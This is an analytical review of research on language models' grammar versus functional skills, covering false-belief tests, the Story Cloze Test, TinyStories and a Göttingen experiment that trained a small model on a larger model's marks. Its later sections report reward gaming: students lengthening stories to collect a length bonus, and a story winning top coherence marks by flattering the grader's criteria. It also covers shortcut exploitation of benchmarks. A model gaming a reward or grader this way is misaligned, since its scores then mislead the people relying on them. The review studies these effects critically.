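The larger model makes a different mistake. It usually gives the wrong place when Ed has watched Seana move the keys and the text uses the verb "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model has learned that English speakers tend to say "Ed thinks" when Ed may be wrong and "Ed knows" when he is right. To test the effect of the verb, they took a version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions and measured how its internal activity differed between the two wordings. Adding that difference to the "goes to get" items improved its answers about false beliefs and worsened its answers about true ones. So a correct answer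 about a false belief may depend much more on the word "thinks" than on what Ed saw.

The size of a gap between form and function can also mislead. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared the two in Pythia, a family of small open models. The largest model tested, at 1.4 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on BLiMP and averaged 75.7% on three functional tests of practical knowledge of the physical world, keeping track of a situation, and spotting absurdities. Saldaña Ulloa calls the 6.7-point gap modest and notes that the situation items were made for the study from templates and that there is no human score for comparison.

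The lack of a human score on the functional tests is a serious problem. People get about 89% on BLiMP, so the model was nearly seven points behind them in grammar. If people would get 95% on the functional tests, the model was 19 points behind them there. But if some items are confusing and people would get only 80%, the model was about four points behind, which is closer to human level than it was in grammar.

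### A different ability or a harder task

Functional skills might come later than grammar because they are harder, or because text contains fewer examples of them. The order alone doesn't show that the two are separate, just as children learning to add before they learn to divide doesn't show that division needs a separate part of the mind.

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, show that even large models fail on some grammatical rules. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scores 84.2% on BLiMP overall but 49.6%, no better than guessing, on pairs like "It's himself that Jonas blamed" and the unacceptable "It's himself that blamed Jonas". A 124-million-parameter model they trained on 100 million tokens scored 37.2% on these pairs. When they replaced 1% of its training text with passages containing about 3,000 examples of the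 construction, the score rose to 78.9%. With about 30 examples, it still reached 72.3%.

The same treatment helped with eight of the nine rules the small model had done worst on, so most of its failures came from a lack of examples rather than an inability to learn. Failures on false beliefs could have the same cause. A comparable experiment would add stories about mistaken characters to the training text, then test the model on a different kind of mistake so that it could not succeed by learning the format.

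The order in which models learn skills doesn't exactly match the division between formal and functional competence, either. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* included a task of telling balanced brackets from unbalanced ones, which doesn't involve English. OLMo 2 learned this task before grammar, though it may have used a shortcut, such as the rule that a square bracket never closes a round one.

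The phrase "let alone" provides better evidence of a real difference. Someone who says "Jonas can't boil an egg, let alone bake a cake" implies that baking a cake is harder. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) found that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned the grammar of this phrase but not its meaning. Every sentence that teaches the grammar is also an example of the meaning, so a shortage of sentences can't be the whole explanation. But the meaning may take more examples to learn, because a reader has to know something about eggs and cakes to understand the comparison. It is also debatable whether this is a functional failure, since Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and phrases as formal competence.

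In patients, researchers could rule out that one ability was just harder than the other, because people with aphasia and people with Alzheimer's disease had opposite problems. Studies of training rarely offer such a contrast, since models usually learn grammar first. The circuit comparisons come closer, because formal circuits do badly on functional tasks and vice versa. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the order of learning is, even if the difference between the mechanisms is small.

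### The gap in late 2026

Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs were close to human level in English grammar but "patchy" in functional competence. Their examples of weak reasoning came from GPT-3 and GPT-4, and their judgement is now out of date for formal reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Outside experts accepted the proof the next month, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. An AI that can do this might still write a story in which someone lays twelve plates for eleven people, but not because it can't do the arithmetic.

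The proof is consistent with their main argument that next-word prediction alone gives a model grammar but not necessarily functional skills. They noted that developers were already turning to further training and external tools for those skills, and today's leading models go through a great deal of such training. Mathematics is especially suited to it because a program can check a proof and return an exact score, but no program can check in the same way whether Jonas has a reason to go to the cellar.

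It is harder to say how far the other three domains still lag. The clearest recorded weakness is in social reasoning, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, not the leading models of late 2026. In their tests, training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at false-belief questions with the "goes to get" wording. But the tests only compared the probabilities that models assigned to two place names, so the models could not reason in writing before answering.

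The evidence on world knowledge and situation modelling also comes from fairly small models, some of which already do well. One of the five models that Hanna and colleagues studied got 99% of the box questions right, and all five named at least 93% of the capitals correctly. But the box questions state where each object is and ask about it almost immediately. A storyteller has to decide where an object such as a key is, and remember its location for as long as a character might need it.

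## From choosing an ending to writing a story: the Story Cloze Test and TinyStories

In 2016 language models could hardly write a story good enough to evaluate, so researchers tested them on stories that people had written. The best-known test, the Story Cloze Test, asked a program to choose the right ending to a four-sentence story from two options. This seemed to require understanding the story, but within a year a simple program did well by reading only the endings. By 2023 researchers were asking even very small models to write the endings themselves, as in TinyStories. Models could no longer use the same shortcut, but their results were much harder to score.

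### Choosing the right ending

In a cloze test, a reader fills in a missing part of a text. In an earlier version for stories, programs guessed the missing event in a chain of events. They got better at this without learning much about events, because always guessing that somebody "said" something worked well. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Story Cloze Test as a replacement.

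To build the Story Cloze Test, researchers first paid 932 online workers to write 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life. Then they showed workers the first four sentences of 13,500 stories and asked them to write a right ending and a wrong one. Each ending had to involve a character from the story and make sense on its own, so that a program couldn't reject the wrong one just because it was absurd.

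In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city. Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The two possible endings are "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and "Karen hated her roommate." Both are grammatical, so choosing between them depends on knowing how people come to like each other.

Three more workers rated every completed story. Mostafazadeh and colleagues kept an item only if all three gave the top rating to the story with the right ending and a neutral rating to the other. That left 3,742 items, half for developing programs and half for testing them. People scored 100%, which isn't surprising, since the researchers had removed every item that the raters disagreed on.

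Programs did only slightly better than chance. Always choosing the first ending was right 51.3% of the time, and choosing the ending that shared more wording with the story was right 49.4%. The best program, a neural network trained on the five-sentence stories, scored 58.5%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that any model that did well on the test would show some deeper understanding of stories.

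### Right answers without the story

The same worker wrote both endings of each item, so differences between writers couldn't reveal the answer. But people also write differently when asked to write a wrong ending. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple statistical classifier on the endings alone. The classifier used each ending's length, short sequences of letters, and short sequences of words in which a label such as "noun" or "verb" replaced the less common words. It picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, almost 14 percentage points more than the best of the original programs.

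Right endings were slightly longer (8.75 words on average, against 8.47) and contained more pronouns, adjectives and uses of "and". Wrong endings more often began with a name, ended with a noun and used negative words such as "hates". The item about Karen partly fits this pattern. Its wrong ending is shorter, has no adjective and contains "hated", but both endings begin with her name and end with "roommate".

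Schwartz and colleagues also tried a language model that did read the story. Choosing the ending it found more probable after the story worked only 55% of the time, because some sentences are fairly probable whatever comes before them. To correct for this, they divided one probability by another:

p(ending | story) / p(ending)

A high value means the story makes the ending much more likely than it would be on its own. Using this measure raised accuracy to 67.7%, still lower than the classifier's score. Combining the measure with the classifier gave 75.2%, the best result at the time.

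Sharma, Allen and colleagues, including two of the test's creators, tried to repair it in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (2018). They found more cues that gave away the answer. For instance, "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because it was the first thing workers thought of when they needed to swap an object. For the new version, workers created wrong endings by editing a story's real last sentence until the story stopped making sense, rather than writing them from scratch. They had to keep the sentence within three words of its original length and couldn't simply insert "not".

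A model given only the endings scored 71.5% on the old test and 64.4% on the new one. The best system of the time fell much further, from 77.6% to 60.8%. It was designed to track a story's events, mood and topic, but it now did worse than the model that used only the endings. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that 64.4% was still high for a model that wasn't given the story.

Scores rose sharply once researchers used models pretrained on large amounts of text. *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) extended BERT, a pretrained model from Google, with a component that compares the endings. This model scored 90.1% on the old test and 82.0% on the repaired one. Given only the endings, it still scored 80.6% and 69.1%. So on the repaired test it beat guessing by 32 points, 19 of which it could get without the story.

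Even when the model had the whole story, its score depended mostly on the fourth sentence. Leaving out any one of the first three sentences changed the score on the repaired test by no more than 0.2 points, while leaving out the fourth lowered it by about 7. Shuffling the sentences lowered it by only 3.2. In the fourth sentence of one item from the old test, Janet's wrestling match "ended in a tie". In the wrong ending she wins the first place trophy, so a reader can rule that ending out without knowing how hard she trained.

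That is a fault in the items as much as in the model. People can recover the order of the original stories. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues shuffled 50 randomly chosen stories and had five workers rearrange each one, the majority restored the original order in 43. But the test doesn't require much of this ability. Today's leading models would very likely score higher than BERT did, but the score alone wouldn't show how much of it came from following the story.

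### The case for writing over choosing

Workers still had to write the wrong endings for the repaired test. A wrong ending has to be natural enough to make sense on its own but bad enough for people to agree that it is wrong, and any habit in how workers achieve this becomes a clue. A model that writes its own ending has to invent what happens after the concert. It gets no such clue and can't score 50% by guessing.

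Eldan and Li (2023) also objected in *TinyStories* that most benchmarks for models that generate text accept only a single word or short phrase as the answer, so researchers learn little about how well a model produces language. A choice between two endings is either right or wrong, but graders can mark a written story separately for its grammar and for whether it makes sense. Glosser and Deser relied on the same distinction when they studied the speech of patients with brain damage.

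Other multiple-choice tests may be less prone to the shortcuts found in the Story Cloze Test. Schwartz and colleagues tried their classifier on another collection of common-sense questions, whose writers were told to be brief and avoid names and slang. The classifier scored 53.2%, close to guessing, although the collection was also smaller. They also suggested having people rate naturally occurring sentences for coherence instead of inventing bad ones.

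A big advantage of asking a model to choose an ending is that the test has an answer key, so anyone can mark it and get the same result. If the model writes its own ending, such as Karen and her roommate missing the last bus home and walking until dawn, someone has to judge how good it is.

### Small models and simple stories

Eldan and Li wanted to know how small a model could be and still write coherent English. Models with about 125 million parameters, trained on text from the internet, could rarely write more than a few coherent words. This might be because English is too hard for a small model, or because the internet covers too many subjects for a small model to learn.

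To find out, they made a collection of much simpler text. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Without further guidance, these models tend to write very similar stories, so each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 basic words. Some requests also specified features such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One request included the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and specified a bad ending. In the resulting story, Lily decorates her room in an ancient house, and then a storm brings the roof down on her decorations.

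Eldan and Li trained models with roughly 1 million to 80 million parameters on these stories, varying their width (how many numbers a model uses to represent each token) and depth (its number of layers). To test the models, they wrote about 50 story openings, most of which broke off mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times.

GPT-4 then marked the completions. Its instructions described the text as an exercise in which a student had to finish a story, with three asterisks showing where the student's part began. GPT-4 first had to give a general assessment of whether that part was grammatical, was consistent with the opening, and properly completed the broken sentence. It then had to give marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency, and guess the student's age. Consistency here mainly means agreement with the opening, so it doesn't fully cover contradictions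 within the completion.

These are the average marks for models with eight layers:

| Width | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 128 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| 256 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| 512 | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| 768 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| 1,024 | 8.25 | 8.92 | 7.13 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The model of width 256, with fewer than 10 million parameters, beat a version of GPT-2 with 774 million, which scored 6.43 for grammar, 6.04 for consistency and 4.30 for creativity. But GPT-2 was trained on web pages and didn't necessarily continue a children's story as a children's story. Given an opening about a sad, talking pumpkin, the largest GPT-2 model produced what reads like an interview with an athlete. So part of the small models' lead comes from training on the right genre.

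### Which mark levels off first

Eldan and Li concluded that grammar emerges first, then consistency, then creativity. During training, the grammar score stopped rising before the other two. The order is also clear in the smallest models. At width 64, a model writes fairly grammatical text that has little to do with the opening. Doubling the width adds 2.65 points for consistency but only 1.09 for grammar.

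In larger models the order is harder to see, because consistency overtakes grammar at width 256. That doesn't mean these models are better at consistency, since GPT-4 marks grammar more strictly and gave its own completions only 8.75 for it. To make the marks comparable, Eldan and Li rescaled them:

rescaled mark = (model's mark − lowest mark) / (highest mark − lowest mark)

The weakest model then gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1. At width 512 with eight layers, the rescaled marks are 0.91 for grammar, 0.87 for consistency and 0.74 for creativity. At width 256 with twelve layers, grammar and consistency are both 0.79. Above the smallest sizes, there is little evidence that grammar is ahead of consistency, but creativity is clearly behind both. The creativity mark also flattens out, rising by less than 0.3 between width 512 and width 1,024. Eldan and Li suggest that creativity depends more on the size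 of the model and of its training data. The stories may also be too simple to allow much creativity.

Depth affects consistency more than grammar. At width 768, going from one layer to eight raises the consistency mark from 7.25 to 9.34 and the grammar mark from 7.35 to 8.62. Eldan and Li also gave the models short openings that tested either knowledge of common facts or the ability to keep track of a situation. In one, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack, and reaches into the bag again. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters had her take out the apple, while an eight-layer model with 8.3 million parameters had her take out the carrot.

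This is entity tracking, which would also have kept Ada's key in the blue jar. A model with one layer can gather information from earlier words only once. To produce "carrot", it has to work out both what was in the bag and what has since left it, which is probably too much for one step.

Width seemed to matter more for facts. The narrowest model, with eight layers, got none of the factual openings right but sometimes kept track of the situation, whereas the wide model with one layer did the reverse. This is weak evidence of a split between world knowledge and situation modelling, because the published examples consist of only nine factual and six tracking openings, with one completion per model. Eldan and Li call their findings on width and depth "only suggestive".

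### Lucy and the ladder

In one of the longer openings, a girl called Lucy climbs a ladder leaning on a wall in the park. When she reaches the top, the ladder falls and she is stuck. A park ranger notices her and shouts something, and the model has to continue from there.

In the one-layer model's story, the ranger promises to rescue Lucy. The next sentence is "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy." She then thanks the ranger for rescuing her, and he tells her twice that she is welcome.

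The grammar is correct, and "Lucy quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued" would be a good start to the sentence if the next word were someone else's name. But Lucy is already at the top, the ladder is on the ground, and she can't be both the rescuer and the person in trouble. The thanks are also misplaced, because the ranger has only shouted. The model's text keeps the outline of a rescue, in which someone is stuck, someone climbs and someone says thank you, but it mixes up who does what.

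GPT-4 gave this completion 8 for grammar, 3 for creativity and 7 for consistency. The consistency score is hard to justify, because a much more sensible story by a two-layer model got only 4. That story has only one Lucy, though she thanks the ranger for his advice and climbs back down a ladder that has already fallen. The best-marked completion got 9 for consistency, although the ranger lifts Lucy "off the ladder" just after she tells him that it fell.

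Eldan and Li averaged GPT-4's marks over about 500 completions per model, so a few odd marks hardly affect the results. But averaging doesn't help if GPT-4 regularly makes the same kind of grading mistake.

### How far to trust the marks

One such mistake would be to let one mark affect another. GPT-4 wrote a single general assessment of each completion and then gave all its marks together, so a bad overall impression could lower every mark. In one example, Katie meets a mean man who wants her cat. In the smallest model's completion, she says that she doesn't want to get hurt, and then says twice that she wants to be his friend. GPT-4 gave this hopeless continuation 2 out of 10 for grammar, although its only visible language mistakes are missing commas.

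If nonsense lowers the grammar mark, the smallest models were better at grammar than their marks suggest. If fluent writing raises the consistency mark, as it may have done for Lucy, some models were less consistent than they appear. Both errors would make grammar's lead over consistency look smaller than it is, so they don't undermine the claim that grammar comes first. But the size of the gap in the table means very little.

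A bigger worry is that GPT models both wrote the training stories and graded the small models' stories. A small model that learns to tell a children's story as GPT-4 would may get higher marks from GPT-4 for that reason alone. Apart from GPT-4's marks, Eldan and Li relied mainly on their own reading of examples. That is enough to show that the stories are much better than GPT-2's, but not to confirm small differences between marks.

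The simple vocabulary also makes consistency easier. A story about a girl, a park and a ranger offers few ways to go wrong, and stock phrases cover a good deal of it. Four of the six small models whose completions Eldan and Li print for Lucy's story include the words "I'm glad I could help". That line fits almost any opening in which somebody needs help, so a model can use it without keeping track of much. (All six completions were the text each model found most likely, which makes them more alike than random samples would be.)

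Eldan and Li checked whether the models were copying. They cut 100 training stories short, had models finish them, and found that the new endings were mostly very different from the originals. Most of the four- or five-word sequences the models produced didn't occur anywhere in the training stories. But Eldan and Li acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that a model takes the plot of a known story and changes the details.

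The vocabulary may be less childlike than intended. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) examined 750 children's stories written by several language models, and none of them kept to words that children know by age six. The TinyStories word list itself includes "ancient".

### Later checks

Several groups have repeated the TinyStories method. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) generated 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese, with more varied sentences and content than TinyStories. Models learned more efficiently from these stories than from TinyStories, and one of the models is now the smallest known to write grammatical English. This makes it unlikely that the original result depended on one particular set of stories.

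*Regional Tiny Stories* (2025) did the same for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, but repeated the main weakness. It compared several models as possible story writers, including one from Meta and one from Anthropic, and chose GPT-4o-mini partly based on the marks GPT-4o gave its stories. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) extends the approach to 17 Indian languages. In preliminary experiments, it reports better story continuation and character consistency than with training on web text.

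Eldan and Li were inspired by young children, who can speak and reason after hearing much less language than an adult has. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested whether simple language helps small models learn, using sets of training text with the same structure but different reading levels. Models trained on complex, adult-level text became about as coherent as those trained on simple text, and did so sooner. The variety of short word sequences in the text was a better predictor than reading level, since a model learns faster when the same sequences recur. So small models may do well on TinyStories because the text is repetitive, and its suitability for three-year-olds may matter little.

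The most serious problem is with the grammar mark. *What Should Baby Models Read?* (2024) compared small models trained on different kinds of text and found that TinyStories was poor preparation for BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs, and EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world. The stories don't contain enough complicated language, and the authors consider the older books on Project Gutenberg, an online library, a better source.

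That is consistent with the high marks GPT-4 gave for grammar, because BLiMP tests constructions a model might never choose to use, while a model writing its own story can stick to sentences like "Lucy was so happy". A grammar mark of 8.6 therefore shows that a model makes few mistakes in the sentences it writes, which is much less than knowing English grammar. Choosing between given sentences is the better test of grammar because the examiner decides what the model has to deal with, which is also why it was the worse test of following a story.

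Even the order of the marks may differ elsewhere. When Mayer Martins and colleagues used a language model's marks for stories as a reward in training, high marks were harder to get for readability than for coherence or creativity.

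## Training a small model on marks for its stories: the Göttingen experiment

Mayer Martins and colleagues at the University of Göttingen used a language model's marks to train small models, whereas Eldan and Li used GPT-4's marks to compare small models after training. In each run, a small model wrote 331,200 short stories and a larger model marked every one. After each batch of 360 stories, a reinforcement learning algorithm used the marks to adjust the small model.

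Mayer Martins and colleagues took the idea for the experiment from how children learn language. They estimate that a child hears between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, while developers train large models on about 10 trillion. Children may need so many fewer words partly because parents and other people respond to what they say, by answering, repeating a sentence or correcting it. A model that learns only by next-word prediction gets no response to what it writes. The researchers wanted to know whether marks for whole stories could replace some of the training text, and whether they would improve functional competence in particular.

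### The student, the teacher and the opening

The small model, or student, is GPT-2-small, an old design with 124 million parameters. It first learned next-word prediction from the BabyLM text, a 100-million-word collection that includes speech to children (29%), books from Project Gutenberg (26%), subtitles (20%) and Wikipedia articles in simple English (15%). The researchers used 90% of this text and went through it ten times, for a total of 900 million words. They saved copies of the student after 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words and gave each copy story training separately.

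Every story starts from the same opening, which introduces "a long, magical tale" and ends mid-sentence with "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". The student continues it for up to 90 tokens. It samples each token at random from its learned probabilities, so it occasionally picks a very unlikely one and has to continue from there.

The larger model, or teacher, is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Mayer Martins and colleagues chose it over two smaller Llama models because its marks were closest to their own impressions of the stories. Its instructions describe a teacher grading a student's story, add "Be nice!", and ask for three marks from 0 to 3 on roughly this scale:

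| Mark | Readability | Narrative coherence | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Severe grammar errors, hard to understand | No story, or too short | Dull or incomprehensible |
| 1 | Noticeable errors, mostly understandable | Confusing, no logical flow | Mostly predictable |
| 2 | A few minor errors | Mostly coherent and not cut off | Fairly creative |
| 3 | Correct and well written | Coherent with a logical structure | Highly original |

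A continuation shorter than a full sentence must get three zeros.

### From marks to a reward

The algorithm needs a single number for each story. Mayer Martins and colleagues add up the three marks, add a bonus for length, and scale the result so that it can't exceed 1:

reward = (sum of marks / 9 + 0.4 × number of words / 100) / 1.4 + KL term

One of the stories they print has marks of 2, 3 and 3 and is 76 words long. The marks contribute 8/9, or 0.889, and the length contributes 0.4 × 0.76, or 0.304. Together that is 1.193, and dividing by 1.4 gives 0.85. Another story begins "she will possess me a descend-weller repwined feast" and has three zeros. It is 25 words long, so it still earns 0.4 × 0.25 / 1.4, or 0.07. (Both results match the printed rewards, which must therefore leave out the KL term.)

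The length bonus is large. One extra mark adds 0.079 to the reward, about the same as 28 extra words. An 80-word story with no marks earns 0.23, while a 25-word story with one mark earns 0.15. A student that can't yet earn marks from the teacher can therefore increase its reward by writing longer stories.

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the probabilities the student assigns to each token move away from those the pretrained model would assign. Without such a penalty, reinforcement learning can produce gibberish that happens to score well. In the Göttingen runs, the divergence rose early in training and then levelled off.

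### Benchmark scores before and after

Mayer Martins and colleagues tested, before and after story training, the student that had 900 million words of pretraining, and compared it with two models from the organisers of the BabyLM challenge. One has the same design as the student and went through all 100 million words ten times. The other, SimPO, learned from corrections instead of marks. It continued passages from the BabyLM text, and Llama 3.1 rewrote the continuations to make them more grammatical, coherent and relevant (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). SimPO then trained on the rewritten versions and learned to prefer them to its own.

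These are the percentages of correct answers, except that GLUE is an average over several comprehension tasks:

| Test | Guessing | Student before | Student after | Pretraining only | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50 | 77.52 | 77.53 | 74.88 | 72.16 |
| BLiMP supplement (dialogue and questions) | 50 | 56.62 | 56.72 | 63.32 | 61.22 |
| EWoK (physical and social knowledge) | 50 | 51.36 | 51.41 | 51.67 | 51.92 |
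| COMPS (properties of concepts) | 50 | 55.20 | 55.18 | 56.17 | 55.05 |
| Entity tracking | 20 | 30.34 | 33.11 | 31.51 | 28.06 |
| GLUE (after extra training on each task) | varies | 53.14 | 52.46 | 52.18 | 50.35 |

Story training left the student model's grammar unchanged. This is a modest achievement, because further training often damages abilities a model already has. It is also expected when a penalty keeps the student close to its pretrained version.

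Entity tracking improved the most, by 2.8 percentage points. In this test, the model reads a description of some numbered boxes and what somebody puts into them, takes out or moves, and then has to identify what a certain box contains at the end. In the BabyLM version, the model assigns probabilities to five possible continuations, only one of which is right. The wrong ones include what used to be in the box, what is in the box next to it, and the result of the latest action. The student's accuracy rose from about 30% to about 33%, compared with 20% for guessing.

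Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that the student improved because telling a coherent story requires keeping track of characters and objects. The improvement is the experiment's most interesting result because the teacher never marked a question about boxes. If the result holds up, practice at storytelling improved a functional skill that a separate test can measure.

The gain may not be reliable, because the score comes from a single training run and the gain is not much larger than the differences that ordinary training choices produce. The organisers' pretrained model has the same design as the student but learned from slightly more text, with a different batch size and a learning rate (which sets how large each adjustment in training is) ten times lower. Compared with the student before story training, it scores 2.6 points lower on BLiMP, 6.7 points higher on the supplement and 1.2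 points higher on entity tracking. Charpentier and colleagues also found that entity tracking scores varied a lot during training. In the track for models trained on up to 100 million words, scores tended to start high, drop, and then rise again.

Another entry makes it less likely that a small model needs practice at telling stories to do better on entity tracking. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes llamalogue, a small model trained only on dialogue. According to the same team's *BabyLM Challenge Poster*, llamalogue did worse than the SimPO model on most formal benchmarks but better on entity tracking.

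Mayer Martins and colleagues also sort the benchmarks in a way that makes the result look tidier than it is. They treat the whole BabyLM set as a measure of formal competence, with entity tracking as a striking exception. By Mahowald and colleagues' definitions, entity tracking and the world knowledge that EWoK tests are both functional. Entity tracking improved a little, but the student's EWoK score was barely above guessing before story training and stayed there afterwards. The lack of improvement on EWoK is unsurprising, because three numbers per story contain very little information about the world.

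### How much pretraining the student needs

Story training did almost nothing for the student that had processed only 20 million words. Its stories became longer, but its marks from the teacher stayed near zero throughout training. The students that had processed 50 million words or more all improved, so Mayer Martins and colleagues place the threshold for benefiting from story training between 20 and 50 million words.

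A threshold should exist because reinforcement learning works by comparing the student's better stories with its worse ones. If nearly every story gets three zeros, the only remaining difference in reward is the length bonus, and the student learned to earn that bonus. Marks can make passable sentences more common only once the student writes them by chance reasonably often.

Above the threshold, the students with 90 and 200 million words gained the most. The student with 900 million gained less but ended with the highest marks and the shortest stories, so it seems to have relied least on the length bonus. Most of the improvement in every run came in the first 100,000 stories.

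The runs with little pretraining also suggest that Llama, the teacher, didn't simply give higher marks to longer text. If it had, the 20-million-word student would have scored well by the end, and it didn't. But the marks and the length bonus aren't independent, because the teacher has instructions to give a story zero for coherence if it is too short. Mayer Martins and colleagues report no run in which the student earned only the length bonus. Such a run would have shown how much of the gain in marks at 90 million words came from writing more.

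### One million words against 410 million

The best-known claim from the experiment is that 1 million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of pretraining. It is based on one comparison between a student pretrained on 90 million words and another pretrained on 500 million, a difference of 410 million. After story training, the first student had an average mark of 2.3, slightly higher than the second had before any story training.

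The average of 2.3 is almost certainly a total out of 9, the sum of three marks from 0 to 3. The group's plots of total marks run from 0 to 9, and the averages for each criterion stay at around 1 or lower. A total of 2.3 means an average of 0.77 per criterion, which is between "severe grammar errors" and "noticeable errors" for readability, and between no story and a confusing one for coherence. One of the late stories by the 90-million-word student got marks of 1, 2 and 1, well above this average, and it includes the sentence "'Cause she really would feel about that she might have recognized her lyrics."

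Both students write badly, and the comparison favours the one with story training. That student had practised on the same opening 331,200 times, and the teacher that provided its reward also gave the final marks. The 500-million-word student had learned largely from conversation and subtitles, so it was not especially likely to continue "Once upon a time" with a long fairy tale. A fairer test would give both students new openings and use a different marker.

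The student's training text has only 90 million words, so the 410 million words after the first pass were about four and a half more passes through the same text. Mayer Martins and colleagues have therefore shown that marks were more useful for this purpose than rereading, a much weaker result than showing that marks could replace 410 million words of new text.

### What counts as a word

The "1 million words" figure very likely counts each mark as one word and leaves out the opening. Three marks for each of 331,200 stories make 993,600, while the 16-word opening, which the student received 331,200 times, would alone add 5.3 million words. Mayer Martins, Bashir and Khalid, in *Model Card for the Preference Optimization Interaction Baseline*, give the figure as "about 1M words as input" without saying what they counted, and the paper lists it only as a limit on the student's input.

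Here are some other ways to count:

| What to count | Millions of words |
|---|---|
| The teacher's marks | 0.99 |
| The opening, every time | 5.3 |
| The opening and the marks | 6.3 |
| The student's own stories | about 20 |
| All of it | about 26 |

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, the llamalogue paper, used a stricter method that counted the tokens in its prompts as well as those in the teacher's responses. By that method, the Göttingen figure would be 6.3 million. The entry was within the rules either way, because Charpentier and colleagues allowed a model up to 100 million words from outside and up to 100 million that it generated itself.

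The method of counting doesn't undermine the claim, because even 26 million is only about a sixteenth of 410 million. But it is odd to count a mark as a word. A choice among four numbers carries at most two bits of information, and a mark's value comes from what went into producing it. Llama had already learned from far more text than any child hears, and it applied this knowledge to every story, so the student needed less text of its own. Children also draw on what their parents have learned, so this isn't a flaw in the analogy, but the experiment shows little about how much text it takes to produce a storyteller from scratch.

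The model told 331,200 stories during training. A child would have to tell about 70 a day from birth to reach that number by the age of 13. Mayer Martins and colleagues acknowledge that the method also takes a lot of computation. Story training took 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on 900 million words took less than 10 processor-hours.

### Does a higher mark mean a better story?

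All of this assumes that the marks measure storytelling. But one of the three criteria, readability, is scored mostly on grammar errors, so a third of the teacher's mark mostly rewards formal competence, although the study is about functional competence. This had less influence than it might have, because the students improved least on readability. Even the 900-million-word student rarely got a 2 for it.

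That is odd for a model that chooses the grammatical sentence in 77.5% of BLiMP's pairs. The models trained on TinyStories, by contrast, wrote clean sentences in their stories but did poorly on BLiMP. The Göttingen student learned from much more varied text, which probably helps it recognise rare constructions but gives it more ways to go wrong when it writes. Drawing tokens at random makes this worse, because one unlikely word can spoil the rest of a sentence.

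The marks for coherence and creativity rose more, but are harder to believe. The story with marks of 2, 3 and 3 earned the highest reward of all 331,200 stories by the 900-million-word student, and Llama gave it full marks for coherence. It contains the phrases "a great story that we cannot bear to believe" and, a little later, "a story that made a great deal of sense". The word "story" occurs five times in 76 words. Its only characters are an unexplained "you" and "us", nothing happens, and it breaks off mid-sentence.

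Mayer Martins and colleagues point out that this text appeals directly to the teacher's criteria. This was probably a lucky accident rather than something the student had learned, because the story was number 8,821, which puts it in the first 3% of training. It does reveal a weakness in the teacher, which gave top marks for coherence to a text that merely mentions a coherent story. Training then makes similar text more likely. The group has published all the stories, so anyone could check whether the student went on to exploit this weakness, starting with a count of how often the word "story" appears in early and late ones.

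The best story by the 90-million-word student got 1 for readability, 2 for coherence and 3 for creativity, and includes the sentence "She introduced her red coat into the eyes of his safety." The scale gives incomprehensible text zero for creativity, but a random combination of words can look highly original.

The group also prints stories picked at random from the first, middle and last third of training. The 90-million-word student's marks rise from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1 and then 1, 2, 1, while the 900-million-word student's marks fall. Its early story, about villagers under a spell, got 1, 2 and 2, although it is cut off, which should rule out a 2 for coherence. Its middle and late stories both got 1, 0 and 0. In the late one, a boy meets a spirit, who says of somebody, "I consider him much creamered after his teeth." Llama's zeros for that story seem right. Three stories per student can't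 show a trend, and the average marks did rise during training. But this student's late samples show no obvious sign of coherence after 300,000 stories of training for it.

The rise in the averages doesn't come simply from less varied text. The student could have raised them by sticking to its most probable words, so the group measured how unpredictable its words were and found that story training hardly changed this.

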